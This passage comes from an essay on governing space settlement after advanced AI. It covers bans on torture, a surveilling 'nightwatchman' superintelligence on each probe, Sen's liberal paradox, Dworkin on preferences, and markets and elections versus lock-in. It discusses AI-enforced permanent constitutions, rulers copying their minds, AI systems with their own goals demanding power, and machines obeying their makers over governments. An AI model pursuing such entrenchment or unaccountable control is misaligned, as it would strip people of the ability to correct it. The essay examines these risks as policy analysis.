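*AI 2040* bans torture and slavery but otherwise lets people do almost anything with their galaxies. Even *Contra the AI 2040 epilogue on permanent inequality*, which rejects the sale of claims, strongly supports the idea of universal rights.

Even an imperfect ban can help a great deal. If it stopped 99 of every 100 people who would otherwise create suffering, the terrible galaxies would fall from 0.1% of the total to 0.001%, and the break-even *k* would rise from 999 to 99,999. Unlike a collective decision about everything, a ban would let people choose any use it didn't forbid, including useless ones.

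It is hard to say exactly what such a ban would forbid. The plan's space supplement says that advanced AI might have to think hard to find the precise limits. It raises the questions of what counts as a negative experience and whether a bad experience might be acceptable if a very good life required it. Marathon runners and mothers in labour suffer, but few people would call either experience torture. Wild animals starve and get eaten, so a strict ban on avoidable suffering could outlaw the wilderness that 40% of people wanted in the earlier example.

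Slavery is also hard to define when people can design minds. A digital servant might be designed to enjoy its work and never want to leave. A person might make a copy of themselves to do an hour's work and then delete it, with the copy's full agreement. If a ban on slavery exempts minds that consent, owners can get around it by creating minds that consent to anything, but a ban that ignores consent may prohibit lives that the people living them would defend.

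A reader of the plan asks why AI systems wise enough to settle these questions shouldn't also settle the rest of moral philosophy. The plan would leave most such questions to AI, but if AI doesn't become wise enough in time, someone will have to write the ban before anyone fully understands what it should cover.

A ban on torture and slavery may leave out things that many people would consider just as bad. Readers of *AI 2040* have argued about settlers who tell their AI systems to keep them faithful to a religion forever, perhaps because their neighbours have done so and they want to seem equally devout. Such a colony could exist without torture or slavery. Some readers expect few settlers to do this and think that beliefs will drift anyway over such long periods. Others would add a right to leave, or a rule against brainwashing, which is harder to define than torture. *Contra the AI 2040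 epilogue on permanent inequality* suggests that forcing children to share their parents' aims could violate universal rights too, but many religious parents would want to know how to distinguish force from education.

### A nightwatchman on every probe

Even a well-written ban needs someone to enforce it. On Earth, the police usually arrive after a crime, but the prospect of punishment deters others. Between galaxies this deterrent fails, because news of a crime could take millions of years to arrive. Forethought adds that each neighbour would prefer to leave the burden and danger of responding to someone else. And if a star system is easier to defend than to attack, torturers could use the same defences as peaceful owners to keep out anyone who tries to stop them.

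Even if each galaxy had only a one-in-a-million chance of falling under the control of someone cruel, it would happen in about 20,000 of them. Forethought wants to prevent other dangers too. Settlers might burn up whole stars in a race to claim more territory, which would favour groups that care only about expanding. Someone might even start a process that destroys everything in a bubble growing at the speed of light. Nobody knows if physics allows this, but if it does, no one would be left to punish the person responsible.

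The proposed solution is the guard described earlier, a superintelligence that travels with each probe. Forethought calls it a nightwatchman, after the philosopher Robert Nozick's term for a state that only protects people and property and enforces contracts. It would work roughly like this:

1. Nobody launches a probe to another star without a nightwatchman on board. The first launches may have to wait until people have agreed on its rules and know more about the dangers.
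2. When the probe arrives, the nightwatchman makes sure that it can always defeat anyone else in the colony. It watches heavy industry, and it checks that any new superintelligence either shares its aims or is unable to interfere.
3. It inspects how colonists use computers and other resources, and stops whatever the rules forbid.
4. It blocks any outgoing probe that lacks a copy of the nightwatchman or breaks the rules against wasteful racing.
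5. If people in different star systems want a binding contract, it can check that each side does its part. It might also collect taxes for shared goods.

The fifth step would make distant trades possible. Suppose someone on Earth agrees to create blissful minds if someone in Andromeda runs copies of him. Without a nightwatchman, he might keep his promise for more than two million years before learning that the other side had cheated from the start. But a nightwatchman that enforced every promise would also enforce Alice's promise to carry out her threat, so its rules would have to exclude promises to carry out threats.

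If its rules covered too much and were hard to change, they could end moral progress everywhere. If they covered too little, someone would find a way around them, and if they were too easy to change, someone might rewrite them. Forethought wants the nightwatchmen to accept new prohibitions that everyone has voted for, but settlers in the outer seven-eighths of the affectable universe could never get their votes back to Earth. Either those settlers would have to obey prohibitions they couldn't vote on, or different regions would end up with different rules.

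Designers would also have to choose between one nightwatchman design and many. Suppose each design has a 1% chance of a fatal flaw. With a single design, there is a 1% chance that every galaxy loses its protection at once. With 100 independent designs, each covering 1% of the galaxies, the chance that at least one fails is 63%. For harms that stay where they start, such as torture, the expected number of unprotected galaxies is the same either way, but using many designs makes it far less likely that all galaxies lose protection together. For a weapon that could destroy the universe, one failure anywhere is enough to lose everything, so a single design is much safer.

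Enforcing prohibitions also reduces privacy. Forethought expects that a nightwatchman might have to watch every large industrial site in its star system, but says it should otherwise let colonists govern themselves. It could tolerate a few tax cheats while being extremely strict about weapons. This works well for theft, since an observer can watch a launch site without reading anyone's mind. Torture would be harder to detect. Forethought notes that a computer running blissful minds probably looks the same from space as one running ordinary minds, and one running tortured minds presumably would too. To enforce a ban on torture, the prohibition with the most support, the nightwatchman would need to look inside the minds that run on every large computer, which may be the most intrusive surveillance that any prohibition requires.

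The nightwatchmen might switch themselves off once the galaxies had drifted too far apart for a disaster in one to reach another. Forethought adds that most lives could come after that point, so only a small fraction of people would ever live under surveillance. But torture can happen within a single galaxy, so people born after the switch-off would also lose their protection from cruelty.

Forethought replies that the alternatives may be worse, since an AI that made every important decision would leave people even less freedom. It also hopes engineers will be able to prove that a nightwatchman can enforce a short list of rules and do nothing else. Nobody can prove that about any powerful AI today, and governments could easily turn the same surveillance against dissidents.

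### Bans on harmless lives

A nightwatchman will enforce a foolish ban as reliably as a wise one, so minorities have good reason to worry about who chooses the bans. A majority might forbid harmless things that a few people value above everything else. Forethought gives the example of MDMA and psychedelic drugs, which most rich countries have made illegal. Someone who believes that only pleasure matters could argue that these countries have banned the best goods money can buy. Supporters of the bans would answer that the drugs cause harm, and people would probably have the same dispute about what to forbid in other galaxies.

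Banning something good can do as much harm as failing to ban something bad. In the earlier example where only 1% of people want the best use, dividing the galaxies gave them an average value of about 11. If the other 99% banned that use because it seemed strange or disgusting, the average would fall to 1. The universe would lose about 90% of its value without most voters noticing.

The usual answer is to give each person some choices that nobody else may overrule. The economist Amartya Sen (1970) gives two examples in *The Impossibility of a Paretian Liberal*. If you want pink walls, society should let you have them even if most people would like your walls white. You should also be free to sleep on your back or your belly, even if a majority is "nosey enough" to have an opinion about it. Sen shows that protecting even this much freedom can conflict with the principle that society should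 prefer one option to another whenever everyone does, which seems impossible to reject.

He considers rules for ranking possible outcomes from better to worse, and asks for three things:

- The rule works whatever preferences people happen to have.
- If everyone prefers one outcome to another, the rule ranks it higher. Economists call this the Pareto principle.
- At least two people each have one choice that is theirs alone. If they prefer one of the two options, the rule ranks it higher, whatever anyone else thinks.

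No rule can do all three without sometimes ranking the options in a circle. Sen's example, which Econlib retells, involves a single copy of *Lady Chatterley's Lover*, a novel once notorious for its sex scenes. Mr Prude wants nobody to read it, but would rather read it himself than let Mr Lewd enjoy it. Mr Lewd would like to read it, but would rather Mr Prude be forced to.

| | Best | Middle | Worst |
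|---|---|---|---|
| Prude | Nobody reads it | Prude reads it | Lewd reads it |
| Lewd | Prude reads it | Lewd reads it | Nobody reads it |

1. Whether Prude reads the book or nobody does is up to Prude. He prefers nobody, so "nobody reads it" ranks above "Prude reads it".
2. Both men would rather have Prude read it than Lewd, so "Prude reads it" ranks above "Lewd reads it".
3. Whether Lewd reads the book or nobody does is up to Lewd. He prefers to read it, so "Lewd reads it" ranks above "nobody reads it".

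The ranking has come back to where it began. Whichever outcome we choose, another one ranks above it.

The same circle can arise even when the two men aren't competing for one book. Suppose the first person alone decides between *w* and *x*, and the second alone decides between *y* and *z*. The first ranks the outcomes *z*, *w*, *x*, *y* from best to worst, and the second ranks them *x*, *y*, *z*, *w*. The first person's right puts *w* above *x*, and both people prefer *x* to *y*. The second person's right puts *y* above *z*, and both prefer *z* to *w*, which completes the circle. Because a rule has to work for all preferences, this one case shows that no rule can always respect both people's rights and the preferences they share.

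The same conflict can arise over galaxies. Suppose Ruth wants to fill her galaxy with temples and Leo wants to fill his with pleasure gardens. Each gets one point for building and loses two if the other builds.

| | Ruth's score | Leo's score |
|---|---|---|
| Both build | −1 | −1 |
| Only Ruth builds | 1 | −2 |
| Only Leo builds | −2 | 1 |
| Neither builds | 0 | 0 |

Each person does better by building, whatever the other does. So if both are free to choose, both build, although both would prefer that the two galaxies stay empty. Individual shares protect their freedom but violate the Pareto principle. A collective decision could leave both galaxies empty, but only by taking away each person's right to build.

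They could also sign a contract to leave both galaxies empty. Many of Sen's critics consider this a sufficient answer, because a right includes the freedom to bargain it away. It probably is sufficient for two neighbours. But with billions of owners, some would leave others to pay, and some would invent offensive plans so that someone would buy them off, as described earlier.

Sen thought that liberty might ultimately depend less on voting rules than on people learning to respect one another's personal choices. If Ruth stopped caring about Leo's gardens, there would be no paradox. But a constitution for the universe can't rely on everyone being so tolerant. *The impossibility of a Paretian republican?* finds a version of the same paradox in the philosopher Philip Pettit's republican account of freedom, and argues that ruling out troublesome preferences isn't an easy way to avoid it. On Pettit's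 account, a person is free only if nobody has arbitrary power over them, so a minority that keeps its wild galaxies only as long as the majority allows it isn't free, even if the majority never interferes.

### Which preferences should count

In a February 1976 New York Review of Books essay on university admissions, the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin took a different approach to meddling. He separated personal preferences, about what a person gets to enjoy, from external preferences, about what other people should get. He argued that people may hold whatever opinions they like about one another's lives, but a government that adds up preferences should ignore the external ones.

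One of his examples is a town that can afford a swimming pool or a theatre but not both. Suppose 40 people want to swim and 45 want to see plays. Another 15 will never use either but think the theatre is immoral.

- Counting every preference: the pool wins by 55 to 45
- Counting only personal preferences: the theatre wins by 45 to 40

In the first count, the theatregoers lose because other people look down on what they enjoy. Dworkin argues that this doesn't treat them as equals. He also objects to well-meaning external preferences. If the 15 had voted for the pool because they admired athletes, each swimmer would have benefited from their own preference and part of someone else's, which is a form of double counting.

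For Ruth and Leo, the rule would count the point each gains from building but ignore the two points each loses when the other builds. Both would build, and neither could complain that the result was inefficient. The rule would also protect people who wanted drugs, strange religions or unusual families in their own galaxies from a majority that merely disapproved.

But almost all preferences about distant galaxies are external. The people who want cities there and the people who want wilderness will never see either. If we ignored them all, we would have almost nothing to count in a vote on what to do with the universe. We would also lose the main justification for the moral public goods described earlier, which people pay for because of what they want for others.

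Michael Winger, a reader from New York, similarly objected at the time that any welfare programme or charity must depend on external preferences. Dworkin replied in The New York Review of Books in July 1976 that such preferences aren't bad in themselves, and that liberals must have some, but that the popularity of a moral opinion can't justify a policy. A welfare programme might be right because it satisfies the personal preferences of the people it affects, or because fairness requires it. In either case, it would be just as right if most people opposed it.

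This supports banning torture but not pleasure gardens. Torture is wrong because of what it does to the victim, who has the strongest possible personal preference against it. The ban would be justified even if 99.9% of people didn't care. Even widespread disgust at the gardens would be no reason to forbid them unless someone in them was harmed.

It is harder to apply when the possible victims don't exist yet and their creator can choose what they will want. A mind built to welcome pain has no personal preference against it. To justify a ban on creating such minds, we need an argument that creating them is wrong, and people will disagree about whether the argument is sound. A majority that settles the disagreement can present its disgust as a moral principle, much as the opponents of the theatre could have done. Leaving the decision to a court or an AI takes away voters' power to correct a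 ban they come to regret.

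## Keeping elections and markets going instead of deciding once

Every scheme discussed so far begins with a founding act, either a division of the galaxies or a vote on how to use them. In *Liberalism Forever*, which the Institute for Law & AI published in August 2026, the philosopher Simon Goldstein and the legal scholar Peter Salib argue that no founding act should settle much. They want markets, regulated by elected governments, to keep making and correcting such decisions for as long as anyone lives in space. Planets would largely govern themselves and belong to federations, with wider federations demanding less of their members.

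People who now predict permanent disaster have been compared to Karl Marx, who saw that industry was pushing wages down and concentrating capital but didn't foresee that elected governments would respond by building welfare states. The comparison is weaker than it looks, because factories in Marx's time needed workers, who could strike.

### What markets would still do

The first argument for markets comes from the economist Friedrich Hayek. An economy depends on many things that people know but can't put into words, and prices reveal this knowledge by making people choose. Maria, who sold her claim for $1,000 in the earlier example, may not have known what two galaxies were worth to her until someone made an offer. An AI planner could process far more data than any ministry, but Goldstein and Salib doubt that it could obtain this knowledge. On Hayek's more radical view, the information doesn't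 exist until somebody faces a price and chooses. A superintelligence might then have to simulate people shopping, which brings back the worry that the simulations could be conscious.

Economists have also proved that, under ideal conditions, a competitive market leaves no way to make anyone better off without making someone else worse off. So even a perfect planner couldn't make everyone better off than the market does, although it might get the same result with fewer resources. A government that dislikes the market's result can redistribute wealth and let people trade again.

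The standard proof that markets are efficient assumes that people care only about their own consumption, but most of what people want done with distant galaxies concerns others. In the earlier model of moral public goods, owners with equal shares who each decided separately spent nothing on the one thing they all valued. Goldstein and Salib leave public goods to governments, so their case for markets depends on their case for elections.

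Goldstein and Salib are unenthusiastic about common ownership and about equal shares for everyone. Nobody has much reason to develop what everyone owns, and small holdings are expensive to combine. With 2.5 galaxies per person, someone who needed a cluster of 1,000 galaxies would have to buy out 400 owners, any of whom could hold out for a higher price. Goldstein and Salib prefer clear, medium-sized holdings. They think these tend to work best even when property first goes to whoever arrives first, because trade then moves it to whoever values it most. Standard Oil, for example, no longer dominates its industry.

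But rivals could drill for oil elsewhere, and the US Supreme Court broke up Standard Oil in 1911. No court on Earth could do that to the owner of a distant galaxy, and nobody can invent a substitute for energy. Trade also favours those who start out rich.

Goldstein and Salib have a better answer to the worry that people with linear preferences would have nothing to trade. The worry assumes that total resources are fixed, but specialisation and invention can increase them. Suppose ships travel at half the speed of light, so settlers can reach an eighth of the affectable universe, or 2.5 billion galaxies. If one group specialises in engines and raises the speed to 60% of light speed, settlers can reach 4.3 billion. The engine makers could trade their design for better computers from another group, and both would gain even if neither cared about the other's aims.

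### What elections would still do

Goldstein and Salib use selectorate theory, a political science model based on how many supporters a leader needs, to explain why elected leaders pay for public goods. Suppose a leader can either give her supporters $1 trillion in cash or spend it on a public good worth $500 to each citizen.

| Supporters she needs | Cash for each supporter | Value of the public good to each | Her best choice |
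|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 nobles | $1 billion | $500 | Cash |
| 5 billion voters | $200 | $500 | The public good |

A politician doesn't have to be kind to choose a public good over cash payments to voters. With a trillion voters, the cash would come to $1 each, so a larger electorate would strengthen the argument, as long as the public good still reached everyone. The argument is weaker for a minority whose votes she doesn't need.

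Elections also let the powerful make promises that others can believe. In a model by the economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson, the rich offer the poor a share of their wealth when a revolt threatens, but everyone knows they could take it back once the danger passes. Giving the poor the vote makes the promise hard to break. The rich might have no reason to make this bargain if AI police could crush any revolt. Goldstein and Salib answer that new technology might give ordinary people terrible weapons, and that AI systems with their own goals might also demand a share. But Kulveit's earlier objection applies here, because a state that feared such weapons might prefer fewer citizens.

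People who can already vote when AI takes their jobs could elect a government that taxes the AI's owners. Kulveit and his colleagues argue that a state funded by such taxes would have little reason to represent its citizens, as in some oil states. Goldstein and Salib reply that those states own their oil, whereas a state that taxes privately owned AI needs the owners to cooperate. They add that Norway has a lot of oil and its government still responds to voters. But Norway was a democracy long before it found oil, and it still relies on human soldiers.

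They say that even if a single company owned all the AI labour, voters could easily take its property. That would be true only if the government's machines obeyed the government rather than the company that made them.

The changes AI may bring strengthen the argument from error correction the most. Voters don't need to know which policy is best, as long as they can tell that things are going badly and remove whoever is in charge. This ability matters more when nobody knows how to govern galaxies. By contrast, Goldstein and Salib concede that the wisdom of large electorates will matter less if AI makes individual predictions very accurate.

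However, a reform passed on Earth to correct a mistake would take 2.5 million years to reach Andromeda. Each region would therefore need its own elections, and a colony could abolish its elections long before anyone outside found out.

### Viatopia and the long reflection

Goldstein and Salib criticise two proposals as "faint-heartedly liberal", by which they mean that the proposals sound liberal but could require illiberal measures in practice. The first is viatopia, Will MacAskill's name for a society that is in a good position to steer itself to a wonderful future. He defines it as a society whose expected value is at least half that of a guaranteed best feasible outcome. They ask what this definition would recommend if society had two options:

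- A small, well-meaning group seizes power. It has a 20% chance of success, and success is worth 50% of the maximum, so the average is 10%.
- Society keeps its markets and elections, which are certain to produce 45% of the maximum.

Only the first option offers any chance of a viatopia, but the second is much better on average. Goldstein and Salib aren't sure which one a supporter of viatopia would choose. MacAskill could choose the second without contradicting himself, because his definition doesn't require people to maximise their chance of crossing the halfway line. The example is still a good warning against making it a goal to cross that line.

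The second proposal is the long reflection, which Ord and MacAskill have defended. Humanity would first make itself safe from disaster and then debate what is good, perhaps for centuries, before doing anything irreversible such as settling other stars. Goldstein and Salib ask what would happen to economic growth in the meantime. At 3% a year, the economy would be about 370 times as large after 200 years, a radical change. Preventing that change might require bans on AI development and space settlement.

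Critics of the long reflection don't see how it would differ, if growth continued, from the debate that free societies have been having for centuries. A superintelligence might do all the reflecting in an hour, but people would then either have to obey its conclusions or be free to ignore them. Supporters could answer that they only want to postpone irreversible steps, and that doing so wouldn't require a ban on growth.

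### How early choices could last anyway

A society that keeps voting can correct its mistakes only if later generations are still able to change what earlier ones set up. Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025) gives several reasons to doubt that they will be. One is that AI could enforce a constitution indefinitely, in four steps:

1. The founders train an AI to understand the constitution and make enforcing it the AI's goal.
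2. They give it the power to do so, for example by building all police and military robots to obey the constitution and to stop anyone from making robots that don't.
3. They store copies of the AI in many places, so that no single accident or attack can destroy them all.
4. As the working copies learn and change, the founders' successors restart the original to check that the copies still have the same goals.

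Forethought compares the last step to calling up the ghosts of James Madison and Alexander Hamilton to ask what they meant. Two rival countries could enforce a treaty the same way if each could inspect the goals of the other's machines.

Rulers might also stop dying. If Stalin had been able to copy his mind, he could have filled the Politburo, the police and the army with copies of himself. A ruler could instead design citizens who approved of the regime, and would not need to spy on them. Even without a dictator, parents might give their children exactly their own values, and people might alter their own minds so that no evidence could change their religion or politics. Moral progress could stop if it depends on new generations seeing things differently.

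In space, the first owners could keep their star systems indefinitely, mainly because of the defender's advantage described earlier. Forethought accepts that owners might trade or give away some of them, but expects the final distribution to depend heavily on the first one. Earth also could not recall settlers who had gone more than halfway to the edge.

Rulers wouldn't need all of this technology at the start. Forethought describes a government that can hold power for 10 years and uses that time to secure the next 20, then the next 40. It calls this "lock-in escape velocity". Suppose the government has a 10% chance of losing power in the first period. If the risk stays at 10% per period, its chance of surviving ten periods, or about 10,000 years, is 35%, and it will eventually fall. If the risk halves each period, it has an 81% chance of never falling.

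Goldstein and Salib think this kind of argument neglects institutions. They point out that *AGI and Lock-In*, a paper by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, assumes a single institution with unchallenged military and economic power, and that no such institution has ever existed. Elections, separate branches of government and individual rights help prevent one from arising. Goldstein and Salib also doubt that groups in a free society would want permanent deals enforced by AI when they could sign contracts or pass laws that last as long as they choose.

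Keeping elections and markets going addresses the fear of a world dictatorship better than it addresses the problem of defence in space. If star systems are easy to defend, thousands of independent owners could each make their own rules permanent without needing to dominate the others. Goldstein and Salib add that markets can serve people well even if their values never improve. But markets don't help a mind that someone has created to suffer, because it has nothing to buy its freedom with.

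### Waiting before anyone leaves

Forethought suggests delaying large-scale settlement to keep more options open. Countries could ban certain uses of space resources, require international approval for them, or agree on norms. The restrictions might take effect only after some trigger, such as the space economy reaching 1% of the size of Earth's.

Forethought also wants major new laws and institutions to lapse unless people renew them. Thomas Jefferson argued that every law naturally expires after 19 years, because the earth belongs to the living. Intelsat, the international project that built the first global communications satellite network, began under interim agreements, and its members started negotiating permanent ones five years later. Countries other than the United States joined partly because they knew the first terms were temporary.

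Waiting a century would mean losing about 300 of 20 billion galaxies. Someone with linear preferences would consider that as bad as a 1 in 67 million chance of losing all 20 billion. The greater danger is that humanity would remain in one solar system, where a single disaster could kill everyone. If waiting raised the chance of extinction by even one in a million, that would be far worse than losing the 300 galaxies. But waiting might also prevent a war over the galaxies. And if a century of thought made the eventual plan 1% better, the delay would be worthwhile unless it added about a 1% chance of extinction.

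A ban on leaving the solar system might also slow growth eventually. The Sun gives off roughly 18 trillion times as much energy as humanity now uses. Humanity would need all of it in about 1,000 years if energy use grew by 3% a year, or in 22 years if energy use doubled every six months.

Forethought thinks the world probably won't choose to wait. It expects widespread settlement to happen perhaps only a few years after people realise it is coming, which leaves little time for a treaty.

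A treaty would also be easy to break. Forethought estimates that sending small probes to every star system in the Milky Way, and to the galaxies beyond it, would take only minutes or hours of the Sun's total energy output. If it took an hour's worth, a company collecting 0.1% of the Sun's energy could save up enough in about six weeks.

Elsewhere, Forethought hopes that rival countries could slow AI development together, because each could watch the other and respond if it cheated. This works less well for space settlement, because nobody could catch a probe already travelling near the speed of light, so the country that cheated first might keep whatever it reached.

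A country far ahead of the others might be able to enforce a delay. On 10 November 2026, Forethought's newsletter *ForeWord* announced a podcast about why SpaceX could give the United States around 99% of the world's launch capacity once its Starship rocket is flying. The podcast covers whether the US could use that lead to shut rivals out of space, and how they might fight back, for example by hacking or attacking launch sites. If the US could shut them out, it could also end the delay whenever it liked, so other countries would have to trust it.

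Whatever happens when a temporary ban expires will favour someone. If settlement becomes legal unless countries renew the ban, the strongest country can block renewal and take what it wants. If the ban continues by default, the wilderness side benefits, as in the earlier bargaining example.

### Is democracy owed to people?

If elected governments seemed likely to handle all this badly, some people would want to replace them. Whether that could be justified depends partly on whether people have a right to democracy or democracy is valuable only for its results.

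Barrett and Schmidt (2022), in *Longtermist Political Philosophy*, examine this question from the standpoint of longtermism, the view that improving the long-term future is among the most important moral priorities. Some philosophers think equal votes are fair whatever results they produce, while others defend democracy for its results. Longtermists can argue that results should decide the matter when enough is at stake, and that the lives of trillions of future people are enough. Barrett and Schmidt cite the philosopher John Halstead's claim that nearly all major theories of democracy already accept the first point.

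A democrat can accept it too and still argue that democracy gets better results. Barrett and Schmidt point out that authoritarian governments have a poor record on the environment. The only systematic attempt they know of to measure how well governments pursue long-term goals found a strong correlation with democracy. They also warn that a permanent state of emergency would invite abuse, and conclude that longtermism seems more likely to strengthen the practical case for democracy than to weaken it. The evidence is limited, since democracies also tend to be richer and no government has managed resources on the scale of a galaxy.

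The idea that democracy is a right could also support longtermism, if that right extends to people born later. The political theorist Ludvig Beckman objects that today's governments don't rule over future people, because future people will be able to repeal today's laws. But they couldn't repeal a constitution that an AI enforced forever. By Beckman's reasoning, the founders of such a constitution would be ruling over people who never had a vote.

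In *Existential Risk and Equal Political Liberty*, Porter and Gibbons make a related challenge to Rawls, who thought that people behind the veil of ignorance would insist on equal political rights for everyone. Porter and Gibbons point out that these people don't know which generation they belong to, so they would want earlier generations to have guarded against existential risks, meaning risks of extinction or permanent oppression.

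They doubt that democracy is always the best system for this. A single vote hardly matters, so most voters have little reason to study complicated dangers or question their own side, and politicians have to think about the next election. The people behind the veil therefore have a significant, though perhaps not decisive, reason to let societies experiment with other systems. These might give ignorant voters less influence or choose legislators by lottery, but they would have to protect all the other basic liberties.

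In Porter and Gibbons's analogy, a man is about to bet on several horse races when he sees a colt limp past with three legs in casts. He knows nothing about the other horses, but he has reason to doubt that this one will win every race.

One democratic answer is that a crowd can be right more often than its members. If each of 10,001 people independently has a 51% chance of being right, the majority will be right about 98% of the time. But if each has a 49% chance, it will be right only about 2% of the time, and Porter and Gibbons think most voters probably have a less than even chance of being right on many important issues. Barrett and Schmidt suggest that experts might not be much better at predicting the distant future, which would be a reason to consult a diverse crowd.

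A stronger answer is that a society must be able to end a failed experiment. A council of experts with AI police could declare its own experiment a success and stay in power. Suppose democracy leaves a 1 in 6 chance of an existential catastrophe this century, which is Ord's estimate of the total risk. If the council cut that chance to 1 in 10 but added a separate 1 in 10 chance of permanent tyranny, the chance of either disaster would rise from 17% to 19%. With different guesses, the council could be the safer choice, but someone who doesn't know the true figures has good reason to prefer a system they can undo.

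A council might also keep its power long after the need for it had ended. Once people lived in thousands of distant galaxies, very few disasters could kill them all.

Supporters of democracy can also appeal to self-respect, because people whose votes carry less weight may conclude that they count for less. Porter and Gibbons set this argument aside, which is one reason they don't call their own argument decisive. They do argue that unequal power needn't imply unequal worth, and point to judges who can overturn laws that elected politicians have passed. But most people can accept a judge's special powers more easily if they have an equal say in choosing the government that appoints her.

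### Who decides how the rules change

Even a society that kept holding elections forever would need rules about who could vote. To stop people from mass-producing AI voters who share their views, Goldstein and Salib suggest that the law could deny votes to AI systems that only do what their owners want, cap the total AI vote, or limit copying. They also suggest that it could require makers to vary the opinions of new minds at random or give them basic liberal values.

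Goldstein and Salib say that many of these rules would have to be ones that ordinary majorities couldn't change, so their plan still includes some founding decisions. Building liberal values into new minds is also one way Forethought thinks today's values could become permanent.

Suppose the founders cap the AI vote at 10% and let a simple majority of the capped vote change the cap. Humans would then have 90% of the vote and could keep the cap forever, however many AI minds there were. If the founders instead gave every mind an equal vote on the cap, 8 trillion AI minds could outvote 8 billion humans and abolish it. Each electorate would probably vote to keep its own power, so holding a vote can't settle which electorate should decide.

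The same thing happens with voting methods today. Forethought notes that researchers have known for decades about better methods than electing whoever gets the most first choices, but hardly any major institution has adopted them. A new method would change who has power, and the people who would have to approve it usually owe their positions to the old one.

People can agree on fair rules more easily before they know who will benefit from them. Goldstein and Salib apply this to AI voters, arguing that if manipulating votes is expensive and nobody knows who would win, everyone should prefer rules that prevent it. That is a reason to write the rules early, whereas the reason for delaying settlement was that people will know more later. They could agree now on how to decide and make the decision later, but the cap on AI votes shows how much the rules can determine the decision.

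Under Jefferson's proposal, every law would expire after 19 years, giving each generation a chance to start again. But this rule is also a law, so it would expire too. The next generation could decline to renew it, adopt a permanent constitution and build machines to enforce it. To prevent that, the founders would have to make the expiry rule permanent.
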